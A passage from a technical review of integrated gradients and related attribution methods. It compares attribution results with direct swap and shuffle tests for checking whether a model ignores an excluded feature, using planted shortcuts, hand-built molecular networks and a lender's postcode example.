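Another test used 15,224 molecules relabelled to fit a hypothesis about a real protein, ADRB2. The labelling rule required a benzene ring and a short carbon chain ending in a charged nitrogen. The network's AUC on held-out molecules was 1.0, but the attribution AUC was 0.11, and IG consistently highlighted only the charged nitrogen. When a molecule was altered to break the rule, the network's predicted probability fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

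These networks resemble a model whose constraint has failed without any loss of accuracy. The researchers used IG to find the failure, but they proved it with altered molecules. One misclassified molecule is enough to show that the network did not learn the rule exactly, but it does not show that IG ranked the other atoms correctly. Altering randomly chosen atoms as well would have shown how much IG helped the search.

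### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested IG and other methods on shortcuts they had added to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. During training, each appeared only in images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

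To determine whether a model depended on a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the model had not assigned to the associated class and counted how many predictions switched to that class. They labeled the model dependent if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every shortcut and every class.

They compared attribution maps by structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images look, with 1 for identical images. The results are therefore similarities and not error rates. These are the figures for IG with a black baseline and the tag as the shortcut:

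| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Dependent and normal models, both on tagged images | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Dependent and normal models, both on untagged images | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

On the hand X-rays, the dependent model's map looked clearly more like the tag than the normal model's did. On the dog photographs, the difference was 0.02, within the standard errors. A developer who looked for attribution on the tag would have found it in both models.

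Some of these false alarms may reflect real but small dependence on the tag. A normal model's score can change when the tag appears, as long as the prediction rarely moves to the tag's class, and IG measures the score. If the tag is bright, the black baseline probably adds to the effect, because it gives bright pixels more attribution.

Reliance on background blur was harder to show. All the methods struggled with it, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Blur removes detail from many pixels and adds no object for a map to highlight.

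Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw attributions from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. When the model depended on a shortcut, their median rating was 3, whether or not they had been warned about shortcuts. People who saw only the model's predictions gave a median rating of 4. The only group that clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures the effect of a concept the user names.

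### The reply, and why a constraint is easier to check

In the hardest setting that Adebayo and colleagues considered, the user doesn't know what the shortcut is and sees only images without it. They concluded that attribution methods do not reveal the problem, but their figures for IG support this less clearly. On untagged images, the maps from dependent and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. The maps did differ, then, although different seeds alone might account for that.

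Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the similarity scores. They made artificial heatmaps that highlighted exactly the right region, and others that were pure noise. On the three kinds of comparison that Adebayo and colleagues used, the ideal maps scored between 0.990 and 1.000 and the noise between 0.965 and 0.996. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had measured a similarity below 0.001 between random images. One possible reason is that SSIM contains constants set by the expected range of values, so almost any two maps score close to 1 if their values are small compared with that range. If that is the reason, the objection applies less to the original figures, which vary widely.

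Their alternative gives an error rate. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that did not, on small images of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from one heatmap whether a model used the shortcut, and tested it on heatmaps from 60 models it had not seen. It was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. On images from the class that the shortcut marked, but without the shortcut itself, it was right 84% to 90% of the time.

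So the heatmaps contained information about a shortcut that was not in the image, although Cardozo and colleagues add that people often can't see this information. But the classifier had learned from models already known to use the same shortcut, and a developer facing an unknown shortcut would have no such models.

Checking a constraint is easier than searching for an unknown shortcut because the developer has already named the feature. The lender knows which column holds the postcode, and a hospital can choose X-rays that show the scanner mark. Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing attributions on inputs that contain the suspected shortcut, for the class that it favours. The developer still needs control models, because false alarms occurred with the tag even though it was known. If a proxy has replaced the excluded feature, the developer may not know what the proxy is and would then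 have to search for it.

### Features that move around the image

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) examined plain gradients, which IG adds up, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They first took ordinary photographs, kept only the pixels with the largest or smallest gradients, and trained new networks on the result. For two standard networks, when they kept less than 40% of the pixels, keeping those with the smallest gradients gave better accuracy. This comparison assumes that the new networks use the same features as the old ones, so Shah et al. also built a dataset in which they knew the relevant feature.

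Each image in Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so the researchers concluded that the networks used only the digit. The gradients still highlighted both blocks.

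*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* uses the term "feature leakage" for gradients that highlight places where the digit appears in other images. When the digit was at the top of every image, the gradients highlighted only the digit. The longer version of the paper reports that networks trained on those images were right only about 55% of the time when the digit was moved to the bottom, so they had not learned to look there. Leakage also disappeared in networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the image.

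A theorem in the paper covers a simplified case in which each input is a row of blocks, with the class signal in one block from the first half and slight noise everywhere. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient has the same size in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half. The gradient therefore shows which blocks can contain the signal, but not which one does in a given input.

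IG can avoid this. Suppose an input has ten numbers, with +1 or −1 in one of the first five positions and zeros elsewhere. The function *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅ classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers. With a baseline of zeros, IG gives the whole score to the one nonzero number, because the others equal their baseline values. In BlockMNIST the second block is not blank, so its lines differ from a black baseline and IG can still give them part of the score.

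Whether leakage is an error depends on the question. The longer version of the paper accepts that the gradients reflect what would happen if the pixels in the other block changed. Drawing a digit there could change the output, so the network depends on those pixels, even though blanking them has no effect. The paper objects that a reader would take the highlighted pattern for the reason behind this prediction. In a check on marks that appear in random corners, like the grey squares in Decoy MNIST, a large gradient in an empty corner is a useful warning that the model responds to marks, but IG with a black baseline would hide that warning.

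### Molecular networks with hand-set weights

McCloskey and colleagues had to use altered molecules to work out whether IG or the network was at fault. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, removed that doubt by setting every weight by hand. They built 14 networks, each detecting one pattern of atoms, and tested each on molecules with its pattern and more than five million without it. The networks made no mistakes, so the correct answer for IG is the set of atoms in the pattern.

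In each layer of these networks, every atom passes messages to the atoms it is bonded to, and a final step, the readout, combines the results. With the main readout, the output is 1 if the pattern is present and 0 otherwise. IG ranked every atom of the pattern above every other atom in 98,815 of 99,029 molecules. The 214 failures all came from three patterns: 39 of 7,660 molecules for Pattern 1, 173 of 1,137 (15%) for Pattern 4, and 2 of 31 for Pattern 5. On molecules without the pattern, IG never singled out an atom. Plain gradients did no better than guessing on any pattern because the output is saturated, or flat, at every real molecule, which is the problem IG was designed to overcome.

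IG did worse with a second readout, which takes a maximum over the atoms, and was perfect for only one of the 14 patterns. When a molecule contains several copies of a pattern, the maximum passes the gradient to only one copy, so IG misses the others.

Pattern 4 shows how a false alarm arises with the main readout. The pattern includes a nitrogen bonded to three carbons. In one molecule the nitrogen has a fourth carbon, a methyl group that is not part of the pattern. The network has one circuit for nitrogens with three carbons and another for nitrogens with four, so it detects the pattern with or without the methyl group. IG still gave the methyl carbon more credit than two atoms that belong to the pattern, for the following reason:

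1. The baseline is all zeros, so a point on the line has every feature of the molecule multiplied by α.
2. A message from a carbon to the nitrogen is the product of three numbers, one each for the carbon, the nitrogen and the bond. Each equals α, so the message is α³.
3. The unit that detects a fourth carbon adds the four messages and subtracts 3, which gives ReLU(4α³ − 3). It is zero until α reaches about 0.91, and it is 1 at the real molecule.
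4. Above 0.91, raising the methyl carbon's own number by a small amount ε raises this unit by α²ε. The methyl group now has a positive slope.
5. The increase passes through three more units. Between about α = 0.96 and the end of the line, where the output is changing from 0 to 1, it also raises the output.
6. At the real molecule, the output is flat again and the methyl carbon has no effect. IG has already added the positive slopes, so the attribution stays positive.

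Removing the methyl group completely leaves the output at 1. But when Matuszek and colleagues removed it only partly, keeping everything else at full strength, the output fell to 0. A partial methyl group blocks the circuit for three carbons but is too weak to activate the one for four. The network therefore depends on the methyl carbon, but only at inputs that do not correspond to any molecule, so a developer who cares only about real molecules would call the attribution a false positive.

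IG can give very different attributions for two networks that perform the same task. For Pattern 12, IG ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules when applied to the original network. Matuszek and colleagues built a second network with extra layers that pass redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. It makes the same predictions for real molecules, but IG ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of the molecules. This does not contradict implementation invariance, because the two networks give different outputs for the scaled-down molecules on the line that IG integrates along.

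IG missed relevant atoms in a third design, a network built with a more conventional type of layer to detect molecules containing both fluorine and a carbonyl group (a carbon with a double bond to oxygen). The network made no errors on about a million molecules, but IG did not rank the atoms perfectly in any of 9,999 molecules, and its mean AUC was 0.71. The network represents oxygen by a list of zeros, which matches the baseline, so oxygen gets no credit. IG also missed the atom next to the fluorine, because the network needs that atom to be present but doesn't use its features.

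McCloskey and colleagues had tested nearly the same rule, and their trained networks scored 0.77 and 0.61. Although the two studies count the relevant atoms slightly differently, a network that certainly follows the rule can evidently score about as low as networks that do not. A low attribution AUC is therefore a reason to alter the input and check how the model's output changes, but it is not enough to fail the model.

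Matuszek and colleagues warn that their networks show a failure is possible, but not how often it occurs in trained networks. The patterns also exclude rings, which this kind of network can't detect reliably.

### Steering features inside GPT-2

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attributions with measured effects in GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. To measure a feature's effect, they "steered" the model by adding a fixed amount of the feature at the last word of a film review, and recorded how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

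The attributions came from a small neural network trained to predict from these features whether a review was positive. The table gives the rank correlation between the attributions and the measured effects across 116 features, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Method | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| IG | 0.278 | −0.046 |
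| Gradient times distance from the baseline | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Only the first two correlations for size were significant after correction for multiple tests. When the researchers steered at every word instead of only the last one, the correlation for IG fell to 0.152 and was no longer significant. The correlation between IG and SHAP was much higher, at 0.617, so agreement between two attribution methods is poor evidence that either is right.

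These figures understate how well IG explains a model, because the attributions describe the small network while the steering acts on GPT-2. The small network may use a feature that GPT-2 ignores when it predicts the next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison to test whether a feature matters to GPT-2 itself. A developer who applies IG directly to the model being checked avoids this mismatch.

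The poor results for direction may also come from averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged signed attributions over 2,000 reviews, with the mean of 100 other reviews as the baseline, so positive and negative attributions mostly cancel. In a linear version of the small network, the remainder is largely sampling noise, and its sign need not match the sign of the feature's weight. The weights had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction, compared with −0.054 for the averaged attributions.

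In another test, they made two kinds of edit, each to 100 sentences, and checked whether attributions could identify the features whose activation had changed. The AUC was 0.792 when they added a clause with a sentiment word. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the AUC for the averaged attributions was 0.509, about chance. They suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many features.

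The paper acknowledges that it covers only one model, one autoencoder, one layer and one task, and that 116 features are too few to rule out modest effects. The steering strength was also set using a different output from the one measured. When the analysis was repeated with ten random sets of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction.

### Error rates

| Study | How the truth was known | What the attributions got right | What they got wrong |
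|---|---|---|---|
| McCloskey and colleagues | Planted rules, then altered molecules | IG led to errors in near-perfect classifiers | Accuracy for single atoms not established |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Adding the shortcut switched over 85% or under 10% of predictions | IG highlighted known tags | IG also highlighted tags in normal models, and struggled with blur |
| Cardozo and colleagues | 100 models with each shortcut and 100 without | Heatmaps identified the type of model 72% to 83% of the time | Wrong 17% to 28% of the time |
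| Shah and colleagues | Blanking one block of the image | Plain gradients highlighted the digit | Plain gradients also highlighted the other block |
| Matuszek and colleagues | Weights set by hand | IG was perfect on 98,815 of 99,029 molecules | 15% failures on Pattern 4, and 100% with a different type of layer |
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | Steering GPT-2 | IG had a correlation of 0.278 with the size of effects | No significant correlation with their direction |

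The failure rate of IG ranges from 0.2% to 100% within the WOMBAT study alone, depending on how the researchers built the network. A lender can't use these figures for its own check, but it can measure a rate on its own data. It could add a flag that predicts repayment in a chosen fraction of the training records, vary that fraction, and train several models at each value. Changing the flag for held-out applicants would show how strongly each model uses it. The lender could then count how many of the models that depend on the flag pass its check, and how many of the others fail.

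## What attributions cannot prove, and direct tests by changing the input

The lender can use a planted flag to measure an error rate for models that use a feature in roughly the same way as the planted models. When a model uses a feature differently, the attribution can fail completely. Two functions small enough to check by hand show this.

### Two misleading zeros

Suppose a developer has constrained a model to use *c* and ignore *s*, but the trained score is min(*c*, *s*), the smaller of the two values. The input is *c* = 1, *s* = 3, and the baseline is zero. On the line between them, *c* = α and *s* = 3α, so *c* is smaller throughout. The slope is therefore 1 in *c* and 0 in *s*, and IG credits *c* with the whole score of 1. Yet setting *s* to 0 lowers the score to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to compare IG with the Shapley value, which gives each feature half the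 credit, and they consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective. The model could therefore pass a check on *s* that uses IG and fail one that uses the Shapley value.

The other function, (*x* − 1)², has one feature and equals 1 at both the baseline, *x* = 0, and the input, *x* = 2. Its slope, 2(*x* − 1), rises steadily from −2 to 2 between these points, so the average slope is zero and IG gives *x* an attribution of zero. However, raising *x* from 2 to 2.1 raises the score from 1 to 1.21.

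| Function, input and feature | IG, zero baseline | Slope at the input | Change in score when the feature is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(*c*, *s*) at (1, 3), feature *s* | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (*x* − 1)² at 2, feature *x* | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Integrated gradients misses both dependences. The slope reveals only the one in the parabola, and setting the feature to 0 reveals only the one in min(*c*, *s*).

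Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish three senses in which a function can ignore a feature:

- **Global:** changing the feature never changes the output, whatever the input.
- **Local:** the output ignores the feature throughout some neighbourhood of one input.
- **Pointwise:** the slope in the feature is zero at one input.

For smooth functions, the global property implies the local one, and the local one implies the pointwise one. Neither implication holds in reverse. Near (1, 3), min(*c*, *s*) does not depend on *s*, but elsewhere it does. The parabola has zero slope at *x* = 1 but is not flat around that point. A nonzero attribution rules out the global property, but a zero attribution does not establish any of the three, because the parabola has none of them at *x* = 2 and its attribution there is still zero.

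Checking attributions at more inputs helps detect dependence that a zero attribution at one input can miss. With the same baseline, the parabola gets an attribution of −1 at *x* = 1. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives a similar example for Shapley values, using the function cos(2π*x*₁) + sin(2π*x*₂). The Shapley value of *x*₁ is cos(2π*x*₁), which is zero at *x*₁ = 0.25 but not in general, so the paper recommends checking how much a feature's attribution varies over the inputs.

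If IG gave a feature zero at every possible input, the function could not depend on it. As the input moves away from the baseline along a straight line, IG adds up the slopes along the way, and the total can stay at zero only if every slope is zero. But a developer has only the inputs in a dataset. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs a function of two features, with data that lie on a ring in the plane, where SHAP gives one feature zero at every data point although the function depends on it. This version of SHAP also evaluates the function at points off the ring, and the researchers used an optimisation program to choose values there that bring the feature's attribution to zero. IG has the same weakness in the example of the lender whose past applicants all earned exactly the local average.

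### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that every complete and linear attribution method, including IG and SHAP, has this weakness when used to infer how a model behaves near an input. For example, a lender might ask whether a small change in postcode average would change an applicant's score.

A test, in their sense, takes the attributions and answers "yes" or "no", possibly with some randomness. Its sensitivity is the probability of "yes" when the score does change, and its specificity is the probability of "no" when it does not. Both depend on the model, so Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case, which is the lowest value over all the models in a class. The theorem is then

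sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

If a developer ignores the model and answers "yes" with probability *p*, the answers have a sensitivity of *p* and a specificity of 1 − *p*. Guessing therefore reaches the limit, and no test based on the attributions can do better.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the class of models must be rich enough that a function can change far from the input while staying the same near it. ReLU networks easily satisfy this. Second, the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood where the function stays the same, to leave room for the change.

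The idea of the proof is to change the function away from the input until the attribution takes any value one likes. Let *x*₁ be income and *x*₂ the postcode average, and compare two models for an applicant at (1, 2), with a baseline of (0, 0):

*f* = *x*₁

*g* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + (4/3) ReLU(1.5 − *x*₂)

The ReLU term in *g* is zero whenever *x*₂ is at least 1.5. Near the applicant, *g* is therefore *x*₁ + *x*₂, and it rises by one unit for every unit of postcode. Along the line from the baseline, the *x*₂ term contributes 2 to the attribution of postcode, while the ReLU term falls from 2 to 0 and contributes −2. Both models have attributions of 1 for income and 0 for postcode.

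A test that uses only these attributions must return "yes" with the same probability *q* for both models. Since *g* responds to postcode near the applicant and *f* does not, the test's sensitivity is at most *q* and its specificity is at most 1 − *q*, which gives the theorem. Replacing 4/3 with another number *K* changes postcode's attribution to 2 − 1.5*K*, which can take any value, but does not change the score near the applicant.

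Computing the integral more accurately or choosing a better threshold doesn't help, because the attributions in this example are exact and identical. In the worst case, adding more baselines doesn't help either. A score could change with postcode only in a small range around the applicant's value, and return to its usual level exactly at that value. Postcode would then get zero attribution from every baseline outside that range.

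### Ordinarily trained networks

The functions in the proof are built to defeat the test, so the theorem alone doesn't show that trained networks behave this way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* therefore includes experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks in the ordinary way on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict how the networks behaved near an input. They reported the results as ROC curves, which show a test's sensitivity at each level of specificity. The curves for the attribution methods lay close to the diagonal line that guessing would produce.

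They also proved an average-case result, that the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. This is weaker than the worst-case main theorem. Guessing at random would get the sign wrong half the time, so the attribution could still be useful but unreliable. The experiments are stronger evidence that the problem matters in practice.

Saturation also makes this kind of mismatch likely in ordinary networks, because IG was designed to credit features even where small changes to them no longer affect the score.

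### How much of the check the theorem affects

Constraint checks often involve questions that are not local. For example, the lender may want to know whether the applicant at (1, 2) would have got a different score with the baseline postcode. Under *g*, the score is 3 with either the applicant's actual postcode average or the baseline value of 0. The zero attribution is therefore correct for this question, although it is wrong about small changes. IG can also be wrong about the baseline question, as in the min(*c*, *s*) example, but that error occurs because the two features interact, and the theorem does not require any interaction.

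A nonzero attribution to an excluded feature proves that the model depends on it, apart from rounding errors, but the worst-case measure doesn't reflect this. Suppose a developer checks whether the score depends on postcode for any input at all, and answers "yes" whenever postcode has a nonzero attribution. The specificity of this test is 1, because postcode always gets zero attribution in a model that ignores it. Its worst-case sensitivity is 0, because of functions like the parabola. The sum is 1, the same as for a developer who always answers "no" and so never detects anything. The theorem therefore weakens the evidence for passing a model but not the evidence for failing one.

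Restricting the class of models can also make attributions informative. In a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by its difference from the baseline gives its weight exactly. In other models, the same division gives the feature's average slope along the line from the baseline to the input. If the developer knows that the slope varies by at most κ along that line, the slope at the input must lie within κ of the average. For the parabola, the slope varies by 4, so the average can be zero even though the slope at the input is 2.

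Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, generalise this idea. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could plausibly be. By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the developer knows only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees. Both can become informative under further conditions. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives one such condition for SHAP, a guarantee that the values stay nearly the same throughout a neighbourhood of the input. This limits how much the model can vary there, because SHAP values and the average output sum to the score. Even then, a plot of SHAP values against a feature can mislead if the model, like min(*c*, *s*), is not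 a sum of separate functions of each feature.

A lender rarely has a guarantee of this kind for a neural network, but it can change the postcode and see how the score responds. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach because, once a developer has defined the question exactly, evaluating the model repeatedly can answer it better than a complicated attribution method.

### Three direct tests

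The developer can intervene on a feature in several ways:

| Test | What the developer does | What the developer records |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Replaces the feature's value in one input and leaves the rest alone | The change in that input's score |
| Shuffle | Exchanges the feature's values at random among the examples | The average size of the change in score |
| Broken correlation | Tests on examples in which the feature no longer predicts the label | The change in accuracy |

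Swapping a feature's value tests dependence directly, so any change in the score proves that the model depends on that feature. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because another value or another applicant might have given a different result. A yes-or-no flag has only one other value, so a single swap shows whether an applicant's score depends on it. Swapping ages would help resolve the conflict between the two measures that Altmeyer and colleagues used on the Give Me Some Credit data.

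Shuffling combines many swaps into one figure. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, describe an index for this:

τ′ = ½ × average of [*f*(*x* with a shuffled value of feature *j*) − *f*(*x*)]²

They cite a proof that τ′ is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the feature. In practice, this result covers only the values and combinations that shuffling can produce, and a finite sample may miss rare ones. In the lender's past records, income and postcode are always identical and have a variance of 1. For the models *f* = *w x*₁ + (1 − *w*)*x*₂, the index τ′ for postcode is therefore (1 − *w*)². It is 0 for the model that uses only income, 0.25 for an equal mixture and 1 for the model that uses only postcode. All these models are equally accurate on the past records.

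The index measures changes in the score, whereas permutation importance usually measures changes in the error. Borgonovo and colleagues show that with squared error the two differ only by a factor of 2 if the model predicts perfectly, but they can disagree if it doesn't. For example, if the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5 and measures only how many decisions are correct, shuffling postcode could lower an applicant's score from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the number of correct decisions.

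The third test measures whether the dependence does harm. The test images of Decoy MNIST provide such a test. A lender could collect data on applicants whose income and postcode average disagree. These inputs are real, which is an advantage over swapping, but the test needs labels. Accuracy can also rise or fall for other reasons, as the experiments with irrelevant image regions showed.

### When integrated gradients equals a swap

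IG and a swap give the same number if the baseline differs from the input in only one feature. By completeness, that feature then gets the whole difference:

IG_*s*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *s*′ in place of *s*)

For min(*c*, *s*) at (1, 3), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the attribution of *s* from 0 to 1. The path from the baseline to the input now holds *c* at 1 and raises *s* from 0 to 3. The slope in *s* is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, so the average slope is 1/3 and the attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which equals the drop in output from setting *s* to 0. If the baseline differs from the input only in a group of features, such as the pixels of a hospital's mark, the attributions of the group sum to the effect of replacing the whole group.

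With such a baseline, two evaluations of the model give the exact answer, so there is no reason to compute the integral, which takes tens or hundreds of gradients and still has a numerical error. The identity is mainly useful for interpreting IG with an ordinary baseline, where every feature changes at once. Any difference between that attribution and the effect of a swap comes from the other features also changing.

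*FlyHack* (2026) measured this difference for the internal parts of a vision model whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections in a brain. It ranked 604 connections by the effect of replacing them and compared this ranking with the one from IG. In its two test cases, IG with a zero baseline had rank correlations of 0.218 and −0.061 with the measured effects. When the baseline matched the replacement values, the correlations rose to 0.638 and 0.118.

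Matching the baseline helped, but IG still changed all 604 connections together along its path. A simpler method, which makes a first-order estimate of each connection's effect, reached 0.813 and 0.762 with the same replacement values. It also depended heavily on matching. When the study replaced connections with their average values, the method's mean correlation was 0.872 with those averages as its baseline and 0.126 with zeros. The study replaced connections, not input features, but a developer who compares IG with a swap should likewise use the same replacement value for both.

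### How many swaps are enough

A continuous feature has too many possible values to try them all. Bilodeau and colleagues give a bound for random swaps. The developer draws *n* new values uniformly from a range of width *d* around the feature's actual value, and answers "yes" if any of them changes the score. Suppose that some value in the range changes the score by at least ε, and that the slope is never steeper than *L*. The score then needs a distance of at least ε/*L* to return to its original level, so every value closer than that also changes the score. These values form an interval of width 2ε/*L*, and the probability that at least one draw falls in it is

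1 − (1 − 2ε/(*Ld*))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, *L* = 1 and *d* = 0.05, each draw has a 40% chance of falling in the interval, so five draws have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of detecting the change. If the feature has no effect in the range, no draw can change the score, so the test gives no false positives.

The formula assumes that the whole interval lies inside the range. If the only value that changes the score by ε is at the edge of the range, half of the interval lies outside. Each draw then has a 20% chance of detecting the change, so five draws detect it only 67% of the time. Reaching 92% takes 12 draws, which still takes little compute.

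The steepness *L* is a bigger problem, because a developer seldom knows it for a neural network. If *L* is 10 instead of 1, each draw has a 4% chance of detecting the change. Five draws then detect it 18% of the time, and the developer needs 63 to reach 92%. A test that finds nothing is therefore only as convincing as the assumed limit on the slope. Developers also learn little from attributions when the model's function can bend freely, but they can make a direct test stronger by drawing more values.

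The number of queries needed rises quickly when several features have to change together. If *L* limits the change in score relative to the largest change in any one feature, the chance that one draw succeeds is 0.4 to the power *k* for *k* features. For ten features this is about one in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues put the number of queries for ten features at roughly 20,000, which the formula converts to an 88% chance of at least one success. About 22,000 would give 90%. If the sensitive point is in a corner of the range, the chance per draw is 0.2 to the power ten, and reaching 90% takes more than 22 million queries.

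Testing ten features one at a time, with five draws each, takes only 50 queries, so a lender can easily test a single postcode field it has excluded. But a hospital that wants to know whether any combination of pixels in a region affects the diagnosis cannot search the combinations at random. It has to choose a few meaningful replacements, such as the same region from another scanner's images.

### Inputs that could not occur

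Direct tests also have limits. A changed image can lower the score simply because it resembles nothing in the training data, as with the ImageNet photographs that lost 90% of their pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this less of a concern for linear and logistic models, whose simple form rules out strange interactions.

Shuffling tabular data has the same problem. Hooker and Mentch's *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women, so the measured importance depends on how the model responds to a combination that does not occur in real data.

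Hooker and Mentch measured the effect in a simulation with ten features and a known linear formula. Five features had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Shuffling should have ranked the five equally. In random forests and small neural networks trained on 2,000 examples, it ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The rankings were correct when the features were independent. Linear models gave the correct ranking in both cases.

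In another simulation, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data where the outcome depended only on *x*₁, but *x*₂ was strongly correlated with *x*₁. Predictions varied much more between networks away from the data than near it. Shuffling *x*₂ creates inputs in those distant regions, so part of the apparent importance of *x*₂ comes from chance variation in training.

Hooker and Mentch treat these results as errors because they want to know which features matter to the outcome. For a constraint check, the results are correct, because a network whose score changes when *x*₂ changes does depend on *x*₂, even if only for impossible inputs. The developer then has to decide whether that dependence matters. A lender, for example, can look at which swaps changed the score most and ask whether any real applicant could have those values.

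### Correlated features

One way to avoid impossible inputs is to replace a feature only with values that are plausible given the other features. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature to a normal distribution, predict the feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back. They prove that the altered records follow the same distribution as the originals if the correlations have a form called a Gaussian copula.

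For a constraint check, this can remove the very cases the developer needs. Suppose again that every past applicant earned exactly the local average. Income then predicts postcode perfectly and there are no errors to shuffle, so postcode gets zero importance even in the model that uses nothing else. With a correlation of ρ between the two features, the restricted version of the index for the lender's linear models is

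(1 − *w*)² (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.95, the model that uses only postcode scores about 0.10 instead of 1. Hooker and Mentch call this reduction the compensation effect. They note that dividing by the appropriate factor, here 1 − ρ², would correct it, but the correction is exact only in linear models. A lender that tolerates an index of up to 0.15 would pass all of these models on the restricted test, although the one that uses only postcode would fail an unrestricted shuffle.

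The restricted shuffle can miss a dependence but cannot falsely show one, because changing an unused feature cannot change the score. Attribution methods that sample realistic combinations of feature values can credit unused features, as one version of SHAP did with body mass index in one model. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that mixing values freely gives unused features zero credit but requires evaluating the model on impossible combinations.

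Swapping ethnicity in the input also does not detect a proxy such as postcode. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish two fairness requirements. The first is that the function ignore the protected attribute. The second, demographic parity, is that the predictions be statistically independent of it. A swap tests only the first, which a model can satisfy while approving one group far more often than another.

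Hooker and Mentch recommend training a new model without the feature as one alternative to shuffling it. In their data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked as important when they shuffled it without retraining, but low when they trained a new model after shuffling it. As with the lender who deletes income and retrains, the second result shows only that the other features could largely replace temperature.

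### Redundant features

Swapping one feature at a time can miss a dependence that two features share. Suppose that a hospital's X-rays carry two identical marks, *s*₁ and *s*₂, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and that the trained score contains the term

1 − ReLU(1 − *s*₁ − *s*₂)

This equals 1 if either mark is present. On an X-ray with both marks, removing either one alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 1. IG with a baseline of zero does better here than the single swaps. The score rises along the first half of the line and is flat along the second, so each mark has an average slope of 0.5 and gets an attribution of 0.5.

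Hooker and Mentch know of no more reliable way to test redundant features than changing them in pairs. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features, but IG can help narrow down which to try. Here the two marks would stand out, and removing them together would confirm that the score depends on them. Starting from other inputs also helps, since adding one mark to an X-ray with neither raises the score by 1.

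*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) handles redundancy in text by masking tokens in rounds. It computes the importance of each token, masks the most important tenth, and recomputes importance for the rest, because if two words carry the same information, the second becomes important only after the first is masked. It repeats this until the whole text is masked, and compares the loss of performance at each stage with the loss from masking random tokens. An importance measure passes only if masking the tokens it selects lowers performance more than masking random ones.

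Masking tokens ordinarily creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on. The paper avoids this by first fine-tuning the model on partly masked text, so the model learns to handle hidden words. The paper also checks that each masked text resembles the training texts.

### Faithfulness to interventions the model can handle

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn these concerns into a definition. They call an attribution faithful only with respect to a particular model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. It has to meet two conditions:

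1. **Agreement.** The attribution predicts the effect of each intervention on the output to within ξ.
2. **Validity.** Training has prepared the model for the altered inputs that the interventions produce.

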